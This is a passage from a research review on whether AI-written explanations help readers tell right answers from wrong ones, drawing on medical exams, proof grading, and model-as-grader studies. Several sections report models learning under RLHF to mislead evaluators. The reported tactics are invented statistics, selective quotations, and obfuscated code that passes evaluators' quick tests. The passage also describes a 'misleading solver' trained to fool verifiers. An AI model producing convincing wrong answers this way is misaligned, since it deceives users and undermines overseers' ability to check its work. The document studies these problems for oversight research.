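The researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo. No participant pointed this out, though only 23 answered the questions about the explanations. One of them noticed that some explanations contradicted each other. As in the headline experiment, comparing explanations seems to have revealed a problem that reading them one at a time did not.

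This study had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people can tell them from unfaithful ones. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness, since participants in the exam-problem experiment most often found explanations helpful when the model that wrote them had played no part in producing the answers.

Neither experiment measured whether faithful explanations help people catch wrong answers. Researchers could use Young's materials to test this. They could show people wrong answers that resulted from hints, half with traces that acknowledge the hint and half with traces that don't, and mix in right answers to measure false alarms. If people rejected more of the wrong answers when the trace acknowledged the hint, without rejecting more of the right ones, faithfulness would have helped them.

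## Whether a better explanation means the answer is more likely right

Even an unfaithful explanation can help a reader judge an answer, as long as right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones. Researchers can measure this tendency by scoring explanations for quality and testing how well the scores predict whether the answers are right.

### Rating explanations without the answer key

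Graders rate each explanation without knowing which answers are right. The researchers then pair every explanation of a right answer with every explanation of a wrong one and calculate the AUC, the share of pairs in which the right answer's explanation has the higher rating. A tie counts as half, and random ratings would give an AUC of about 50%.

Suppose a grader gives the explanations of three right answers 5, 4 and 2 points, and the explanations of three wrong answers 4, 3 and 1. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes nine pairs. The right answer's explanation scores higher in six pairs and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 6.5/9, or 72%.

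Suppose the grader knows which answers are wrong and takes a point off the explanation for each, lowering those scores to 3, 2 and 0. The AUC rises to 7.5/9, or 83%, although the explanations are the same. A grader who gave 5 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would reach 100% without reading the explanations.

Many studies record only whether an explanation has some feature, such as a reference to outside facts. The formula is then

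AUC = ½ + ½ (share of right answers with the feature − share of wrong answers with it)

### Expert ratings on medical exams

Many of the available ratings come from medical exams, because the questions have official answers and teachers can judge the explanations. In January 2023, ChatGPT answered 48 of 79 questions correctly on a Korean parasitology exam. In *Are ChatGPT's knowledge and interpretation ability comparable to those of medical students*, Huh (2023) rated 41 of the 48 explanations of right answers as good and the other 7 as needing revision. Of the 31 explanations of wrong answers, he rated 3 as good, 8 as needing revision and 20 as unacceptable.

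These ratings give an AUC of about 93%, which is probably too high. Huh was the only rater, had worked in parasitology for 40 years, and does not report that the correct answers were hidden while he rated. He may have rated some explanations "unacceptable" partly because they led to the wrong answer.

Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, looked for particular features in ChatGPT's explanations. They gave the December 2022 version 189 sample questions from Steps 1 and 2 of the exam. Every response contained a logical justification for its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Information from outside the question was a better indicator of a right answer. On Step 1, it appeared in 92.9% of the responses with right answers and 48.4% of those with wrong ones.

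Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) later tested GPT-4V on 150 image-based questions from a commercial question bank. It answered 95 correctly. In their paper, *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, a doctor, a nurse and a medical student checked its explanations for three features. The table shows both studies' results, with the AUC calculated from the published counts.

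| Study | Feature of the explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilson and colleagues | States the logic behind the choice | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Gilson and colleagues | Uses outside information (Step 1) | 92.9% | 48.4% | 72% |
| Gilson and colleagues | Uses outside information (Step 2) | 89.8% | 62.8% | 64% |
| Yang and colleagues | Interprets the image | 84.2% | 92.7% | 46% |
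| Yang and colleagues | Uses information from the question | 96.8% | 89.1% | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gives comprehensive reasoning | 78.9% | 7.3% | 86% |

Most features that a rater can check for quickly are weak predictors of whether an answer is right. GPT-4V interpreted the image slightly more often when its answer was wrong, but it misread the image in 42 of its 55 wrong answers. ChatGPT stated its logic in all 74 of its wrong answers, but Gilson and colleagues found logical errors in 51 of them.

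Comprehensive reasoning predicts correctness much better, but rating it also requires the most judgment. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong can easily conclude that its explanation overlooks evidence. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the raters knew the right answers when judging this feature, and Gilson and colleagues do not report blinding either.

As earlier in the argument, a visible weakness is more informative than its absence, and here the weakness is a lack of outside information. Across both exam stages, 76% of answers without outside information were wrong, compared with 39% of all answers. Of answers with outside information, 29% were still wrong.

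### A blind comparison with an expert's explanation

Yang and colleagues also had raters compare GPT-4V's explanation with a medical expert's for each of the 150 questions. The raters didn't know which was which or whether GPT-4V had been right. They could prefer either or call it a tie.

| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert | Tie | Preferred GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 19 | 61 | 15 |
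| Wrong | 47 | 8 | 0 |

The AUC is about 84% if a preference for GPT-4V counts as a high score, a tie as a middle score and a preference for the expert as a low score. This is the best evidence from the medical exams that explanations of right answers are better than explanations of wrong ones.

But the blinding was incomplete, because the expert's explanation always supported the right answer. When GPT-4V was wrong, the raters saw explanations for two different answers and only had to decide which answer was right, which medical training helps with. When GPT-4V was right, both explanations supported the same answer, so it was natural to call a tie. A patient who asks a chatbot a question has no expert explanation to compare with the reply.

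*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) automatically compares the words in a model's explanation with the words a simple text classifier relies on. Explanations of right predictions mention more words that support the prediction, and fewer that count against it, than explanations of wrong ones. The classifier in effect makes its own prediction, so the measure partly reflects whether the two systems agree.

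An expert who is properly blinded may still know the answer. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* had physicians in nine specialties answer questions and examine GPT-4V's reasons. Physicians in specialties that answered more questions correctly tended to find more flawed reasons, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. This estimate is rough because it rests on only nine specialties, but it suggests that finding flaws takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

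People without that knowledge, who are the ones who need the explanation, give ratings that barely predict whether the answer is right. In the Theta experiment, participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants found roughly 62% of the traces behind right answers helpful and 51% of the traces behind wrong ones, for an AUC of about 55%. Explanation quality therefore seems to predict correctness well only when experts rate it.

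### Good explanations of wrong answers

Explanations of wrong answers can look as good as explanations of right ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) prints two Qwen models' responses to the same medical question. Both are fluent and confident, with the same length and form, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. The study describes this as typical of wrong answers from the models it tested. A reader who doesn't know the anatomy has no reason to prefer either response.

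Sometimes the explanation of an answer marked wrong is good because the answer is actually right. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, had experts review cases in which GPT-5 disagreed with the official answers of medical benchmarks. Some official answers relied on outdated clinical standards, others were mistakes, and some questions had more than one defensible answer. In several cases the experts preferred GPT-5's response. Such cases lower the measured AUC, because a good explanation of a right answer is counted as a good explanation of a wrong one.

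### Bad explanations of right answers

The opposite mismatch, a correct answer with faulty reasoning, is common in medicine. According to the review *GPT-4 Vision*, one study found that GPT-4V gave faulty reasons for 35% of its correct answers. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, describes a rheumatoid arthritis study in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning traces.

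If both figures describe the same cases, a wrong step is very weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Out of 100 cases, 68 have a flawed trace and only 5 have a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a flawed trace would therefore reject at least 63 correct diagnoses out of 68, or about 93%.

It matters more whether the answer depends on the faulty step. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) examines the steps written by MedGemma, Google's medical model, and marks some as critical. When the answer was right, 75.8% of all steps and 95.1% of critical steps were factually correct. When the answer was wrong, the figures were 54.9% and 68.4%. So about a quarter of the steps behind right answers were false, but few of those were critical.

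A longer trace may also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that DeepSeek-R1's traces in one study were more than twice as long for wrong answers as for right ones. Readers tend to be more confident in an answer when the explanation is longer, though. Traces and explanations are only loosely comparable, because a trace records the model's search for an answer, and harder questions presumably lead to both longer searches and more mistakes.

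### Eight kinds of flaw

Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, built a large collection of critiques of explanations. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered multiple-choice questions on school science and common sense and explained their answers. Each critique names the explanation's most serious flaw, if it has one, and gives the explanation a score from 0 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely correct). The flaws fall into eight categories:

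- misunderstanding the question or the options
- giving no real justification
- stating incorrect information
- missing crucial information
- making an incorrect leap in reasoning
- stopping before the reasoning reaches the answer
- giving an answer that doesn't match the explanation's conclusion
- using irrelevant material

A reader who knows nothing about the subject could notice a missing justification, unfinished reasoning, or an answer that doesn't match the explanation's conclusion. Most of the other flaws take some knowledge to recognize.

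Scores varied widely among both right and wrong answers. Some right answers had explanations that scored 0, and some wrong answers had explanations that made valid points. In critiques that GPT-4 wrote and crowdworkers approved, 13% of the right answers had flawed reasoning.

The automatic critic receives the correct answer along with each question, so these scores do not come from a blind test. Having the answer should push the scores of right and wrong answers further apart, so a blind test would, if anything, show more overlap.

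Models that are about equally accurate can also differ in their explanation scores. GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model got a similar number of the science questions right, but Llama's explanations scored slightly lower and its wrong answers more often contained incorrect information.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Graders may disagree about what counts as a flaw, but a computer program can apply the same standard to thousands of traces. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used a program to check traces from small models they trained from scratch. The models have 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, and learned only from artificial school arithmetic word problems. For the main result, every trace in the training data was valid and had no unnecessary steps.

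The software that generates the problems also records which quantities each step needs, so a program can verify a trace step by step. The program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities recorded for it, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question.

The models trained on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and the researchers then tested them on longer problems, 4,096 at each length. The last column is an estimate that assumes every wrong answer had an invalid trace.

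| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that led to a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 29% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 27% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 30% |

Puduppully and colleagues emphasize that right answers came with invalid traces far more often as the problems got harder. Someone who wants to know whether the model reasons properly therefore learns less and less from a right answer. A reader who wants to know whether the answer is right faces the reverse question, and the last column is more relevant. An invalid trace meant a wrong answer about 70% of the time at every length. On the same assumption, the AUC of the program's verdict falls from almost 100% at 15 operations to about 84% at 23, which is still high. (The assumption is slightly too strong, because the program does not check whether a step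 should add or multiply, so some wrong answers can have traces that pass.)

Readers would do worse than the program. Of the 750 invalid traces behind right answers to the hardest problems, 384 had no errors in form or arithmetic. Their faults could be found only by comparing them with the problem, and usually the fault was a step that used the wrong quantity. In one of the paper's examples, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A step that should add the number of glands to the number of another organ could use the number of manatees instead and still get the right total.

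The program would reject this step even though the problem states that the two numbers are equal. A lenient teacher might accept it as a substitution, so the share of traces that were worthless may be lower than 31.6%.

In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. The models got about 82% of the answers right on problems of familiar length, but none of their traces was valid, so checking the traces could not have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The researchers warn against applying their figures to frontier models, which are vastly larger and trained differently.

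### Models as graders in 2024

A person can rarely check a long derivation as thoroughly as a program can, but most explanations are in ordinary language, which such a program cannot parse. Developers increasingly use language models to check these explanations instead.

In an early test, 12 models did poorly at detecting errors in responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 of the two models' responses in a benchmark called ReaLMistake, and experts labelled the errors. The tasks were to write mathematical word problems that met a list of requirements, check claims against evidence, and decide whether questions were answerable.

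When checking GPT-4's responses, a newer version of GPT-4 caught 59.5% of the faulty word problems, 11.9% of the faulty claim checks and 12.6% of the faulty judgments about answerability. Human experts caught 82% to 95%. When the newer version reported an error, it was right about nine times out of ten. But its approval was weak evidence that a response was correct. About 63% of all the claim checks contained an error, and by a rough calculation, so did about 60% of those it passed.

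Some correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons, but a simple count of correct verdicts still includes them. Kamoi and colleagues read a sample of the detectors' explanations and found that models anyone can download were often right that a response contained an error but wrong about what it was. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better but still made such mistakes, mainly with the word problems.

The detectors were also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts raised the share of errors they caught by an average of 16 or 27 percentage points, depending on the rest of the prompt, but had little effect on the strongest models.

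### Finding the first wrong step

Asking a grader to locate an error makes a lucky guess less likely. *FaithSieve* (2026), which concerns mathematical proofs, uses both binary accuracy, which is how often a grader correctly calls a proof valid or invalid, and exact accuracy, which also requires the grader to name the first wrong step of an invalid proof.

The first wrong step in an explanation is often easy to miss. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had people label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to difficult mathematics problems, written by leading models of 2025. They judged 42% of the steps incorrect. Errors tended to appear in the middle, after a few correct steps, where a reader who checks only the beginning and the end would miss them. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct, so the share of correct steps can make a failed solution look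 better than it is.

Models in 2025 also struggled with students' solutions. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Qwen2.5-72B-Math could solve a problem without help, but when it tried to correct a student's solution to the same problem by rewriting it, it often left the first error in place and made false deductions later, possibly to reach the known final answer.

The best recent test is *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. Physicists and language models separately looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements.

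All 83 wrong answers had a false step, and so did 24 of the 154 right ones. A reader who spotted every false step and trusted only solutions without one would have an AUC of about 92%. Most of the 24 errors were harmless. The model corrected the mistake or abandoned that line of thought in eight cases, made a false side remark in seven, and made a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the answer in another seven. In the other two, it reached the right answer by luck. In one of these, it was asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down, and answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

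Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the solutions without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for five of these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flagged and the share of sound solutions it passed, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

| Grader | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
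|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 45.7% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 52.5% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, caught almost three quarters of the flawed solutions with few false alarms. DeepSeek caught the most errors, but it did so by flagging nearly every solution. Gemini was grading some of its own work, and the researchers had consulted Fable on about three disputed solutions, which is too few to explain its lead.

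On average, the eight graders reached a balanced accuracy of 63.7% but named the exact first wrong step in only 26.1% of the flawed solutions. One reason is that the first wrong step can be debatable. When the physicists and the models that prepared the labels both named a step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

### What the answer key does to a grader

Yeadon and colleagues also measured how much a grader's performance depends on knowing the answer. When they gave graders the correct answer and told them it was correct, average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. About a third of the gain came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions. The rest came from solutions with wrong answers, of which the graders flagged about 30 percentage points more. They flagged about 8 points fewer of the solutions that had a right answer but contained a false step, though that difference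 could be chance. A program that only compared final answers with the correct ones would have scored 88.8%.

The researchers then gave seven of the graders a false answer key for 82 solutions with wrong answers, presenting each solution's wrong answer as the correct one. The graders' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. Fable's rate fell from 83.3% with no key to 19.2% with the false one. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had identified exactly where the first error was without a key, it passed the solution when given the false key.

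Graders given a false answer key also reported errors that weren't there. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a false key, graders flagged them as wrong 58 percentage points more often than with the true key. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, they blamed a step in the working rather than the final answer, so their criticism looked like the result of a careful check.

The medical ratings could have the same problem, since most of the raters either knew the right answers or could work them out. Repeating the false-key experiment with human experts would be worthwhile. Correcting the key is important too, because Yeadon and colleagues judged that 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely had a wrong or physically unsound official answer.

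### What automated graders catch in proofs

A proof may have no final answer to check, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as graders of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had also graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Current models can therefore tell sound proofs from flawed ones fairly well, even in difficult mathematics.

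Naik and colleagues found two common ways that graders accept a flawed proof. Graders may repeat the faulty step and approve it, or fill a gap with their own argument and credit the proof for it. The experiment on moral scenarios suggested that human readers may fill gaps in the same way.

One remedy makes use of this habit. The researchers told a grader to repair the proof and then to reject it if the repair was substantial. They used this instruction along with 11 others, and at least one of the 12 led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. (Another model had identified the errors beforehand, with the correct proof to help it, and the researchers checked only 15 of its descriptions.)

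Strict instructions also make graders reject sound proofs. Some of the 12 instructions led the grader to reject up to 37% of them, and a demanding step-by-step prompt from an earlier benchmark sharply reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy for the same reason. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 verdicts from general and specialized prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

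Graders still have trouble telling a fatal flaw from a minor one. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automatic grader that sometimes gave partial credit when a claim the whole proof depended on was false, because it treated the error as a missing justification. Its marks differed from the experts' by more than one point in 23% of cases, and were higher about as often as lower. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that graders of university-level proofs are more lenient in some fields of mathematics than in others.

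A grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on a single proof, because marks that are too high and marks that are too low partly cancel in an average. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average marks that correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with human marks, but the paper still recommends that people check individual results. A reader deciding whether to believe one explanation is also judging an individual result.

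Human marks can also be disputed. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), an automated procedure disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of these disagreements without being told who had given which verdict, and agreed with the automated procedure in 18. Some of the disagreements were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which depends more on the competition's standards than on the mathematics.

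## What happens when models are trained to convince or to be checked

Experts' ratings of explanations predict fairly well whether answers are right, so one might train models to earn high ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, does roughly this. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings.

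Ratings can rise because the model gets more answers right or because its wrong answers look better. In the second case, the ratings become a worse guide to correctness.

### Higher approval with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, both before and after training. Training changes only how convincing the wrong answers are.

| | Before training | After training |
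|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 480 of 600 (80%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 of 400 (40%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| All answers accepted | 640 | 740 |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 15 points |
| False trust | 25% | 35% |

The model's users are worse off, because more of the answers they accept are wrong. A developer who looks only at approval, which rose from 64% to 74%, may still conclude that the model has improved.

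Training that makes wrong answers more convincing can also reduce what the model gains by being right. If the model earns a point whenever a rater accepts an answer, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises its expected reward by R − W, the rater's discrimination. In the example, this gain falls from 0.40 points before training to 0.15 after.

### Wrong answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. They did not tell the model to persuade anyone, whereas researchers in the adviser experiments told models to argue for a side.

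In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena.

In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, but a pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgments.

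Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

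| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

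Accuracy barely changed. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis that uses these results, puts the change at −1.8 points.

These figures also show where the extra approval came from. As shares of all answers,

change in wrong answers accepted = ½ (change in approval + change in mistaken judgments − change in accuracy)

For the general reward, this gives ½ (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 points, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. The same is true of programming if accuracy stayed level. With the task-specific reward, wrong answers gained about 11 points of approval and right answers lost about 5, so evaluators did worse on both.

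Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. They tried at least as hard with the trained model, using the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spending slightly longer on its programs.

### The errors that became harder to see

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes supported one option and then the other, but after training they supported only one. Contradictions are among the flaws readers notice most, so removing them makes a wrong answer much harder to detect, even if the argument is otherwise no better.

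The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with made-up statistics about benefits to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. But a benefit to a national economy doesn't show that publishers benefit, so a reader could have rejected the argument without checking the statistics.

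The trained model was also better at choosing real quotations from the passage that could mislead even evaluators who looked them up. Its errors about cause and effect were subtler.

Wrong programs changed in a similar way, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators found the logic hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easy to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

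When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, accuracy rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. In the reading task, the model's arguments were often unconvincing because it wasn't rewarded for improving them, and many evaluators chose "unsure".

### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the model was given only about the first tenth of each passage. According to GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model was given none of the passage, so its scores could reflect only how an argument sounded, not whether the text supported it.

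They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they neither rewarded deception nor showed the model examples of it.

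The critics are right that this training setup was unusual. When a model can't see the relevant text, trying to be right does little to raise its reward, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The original paper should have described these choices, because it presents its method as standard.

However, the critics did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model still got 28% of the answers wrong after training, and nobody knows whether people would have found those answers more convincing than the earlier wrong ones. A model can become more accurate while people also accept more of its wrong answers. The evaluators in the original experiment had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers, so the training did produce arguments that mislead people.

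The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running tests and did not depend on a missing passage. The training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect in other tasks, where satisfaction and misleading language rose together after RLHF. After the training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test set called Marketplace, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements. These results don't measure how many readers the language misled.

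### Training a model to be checked

Training a model only for correct answers doesn't reward persuasion, but it can make explanations unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school arithmetic problems and rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

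OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from before training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where a reader most needs to check. The overall error rate does not show whether they accepted more wrong solutions or rejected more right ones, and unintelligible text could easily have led them to reject more right ones.

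The researchers' remedy is a game with three roles:

- **The helpful solver** tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- **The misleading solver** tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
- **The verifier**, a much smaller model, tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The two solvers are the same model given different instructions. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the solver's training compute, so that it could stand in for a reader less capable than the model.

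Each round has two stages. The verifier first learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using an answer key and examples from all the earlier rounds. The solver then trains against this verifier. If V is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role, the reward is

- V, if V is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful solver, wrong for the misleading one)
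- −V, if V is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V is zero or negative.

The next verifier trains on the misleading solver's best tricks, so those tricks stop working and the solver has to find new ones. The aim is a verifier with a high R and a low W. Here W is measured on wrong solutions designed to fool the verifier, which is a much stricter test than a model's ordinary mistakes.

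One problem shows how the misleading solver's tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the solver correctly found that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in this version is correct, so a reader can find the error only by going back to the question, which says Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

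### Did people benefit as well?

In the main test with people, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments on an equal mix of correct and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solver's work. By the end, they judged it as well as they had judged solutions from before training, although the model now solved many more problems.

This result is encouraging because solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, even though the training used no human judgments of readability. But it concerns the helpful solver's own mistakes, which nobody designed to fool the reader.

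People also seemed to get worse at judging the misleading solver's work over the rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their judgment during that time and tiredness should have weakened it, so the decline may not be due to the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

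The results depended on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main one, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the solver, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, and that the solver can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They did not tune every setting, so other verifier sizes might work with more tuning.

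### The price of readable solutions

Training with the game raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". Whether better legibility justifies the loss depends on how much readers rely on checking, since a reader who accepts every answer is better off with the more accurate model.

The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. In the game, the same text has to help the model solve the problem and help the reader check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. They add that training the reasoning trace itself to look good might teach a model to hide its intentions.

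*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this with a "translator" that rewrites a fixed solver's solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions appeared easier to read, and accuracy did not fall. But the evidence for readability is qualitative, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

This kind of translation is closer to an after-the-fact explanation than to a reasoning trace, so it can help a reader check an answer without showing how the solver found it.

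### Can people read the traces of current reasoning models?

There is little evidence from human readers on whether reasoning models' traces become as unreadable as the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' first experiment. One might expect them to, because these models learn largely from rewards for correct final answers.

*ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) compared raw traces with two interactive visualizations in a controlled study. With either visualization, people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and felt it took less effort. So the raw text makes traces harder to understand than they need to be. But a reader who follows a model's reasoning may still miss the mistake in it.

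*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) replaces the human reader with a weaker model, as the game does. It measures whether the weaker model can continue successfully from part of a reasoning trace. It also scores traces for repetition, changes of direction and length, with a length score of 1/n for a trace of n tokens.

None of these scores would be a safe training target on its own. The shortest trace may be short because it leaves out steps, and readers miss omissions more often than any other flaw. The summary of R1's integral, which skipped the integrations, would score very well on length. A trace may also lack changes of direction because training has removed the signs of doubt. Testing whether a weaker model can continue the trace is a better measure, but a model can also continue smoothly from a false step.

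Benchmarks could create similar targets. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes that models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions and that graders score the explanations, partly for how convincing they are. Strong explanations of wrong answers could earn partial credit on subjective questions. This is reasonable for an exam, but a developer who trained a model on such scores would reward it for defending wrong answers well.

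### Hurried readers, non-experts and narrow tasks

The readers in both experiments may have had too little time. Most people take about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes. The answer key for those questions came from people without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently find the right answers. With more time, the evaluators would probably have caught more of the errors.

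The three-minute limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change by itself. Wen and colleagues also point out that the raters developers use are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only a minute on a response, less time than the study allowed.

The evaluators were better than typical raters, though they were not experts on the passages. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those who did badly in practice rounds, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. They selected the programmers in a similar way. Neither experiment compared readers of different ability, so experts might not be fooled by the more convincing errors.

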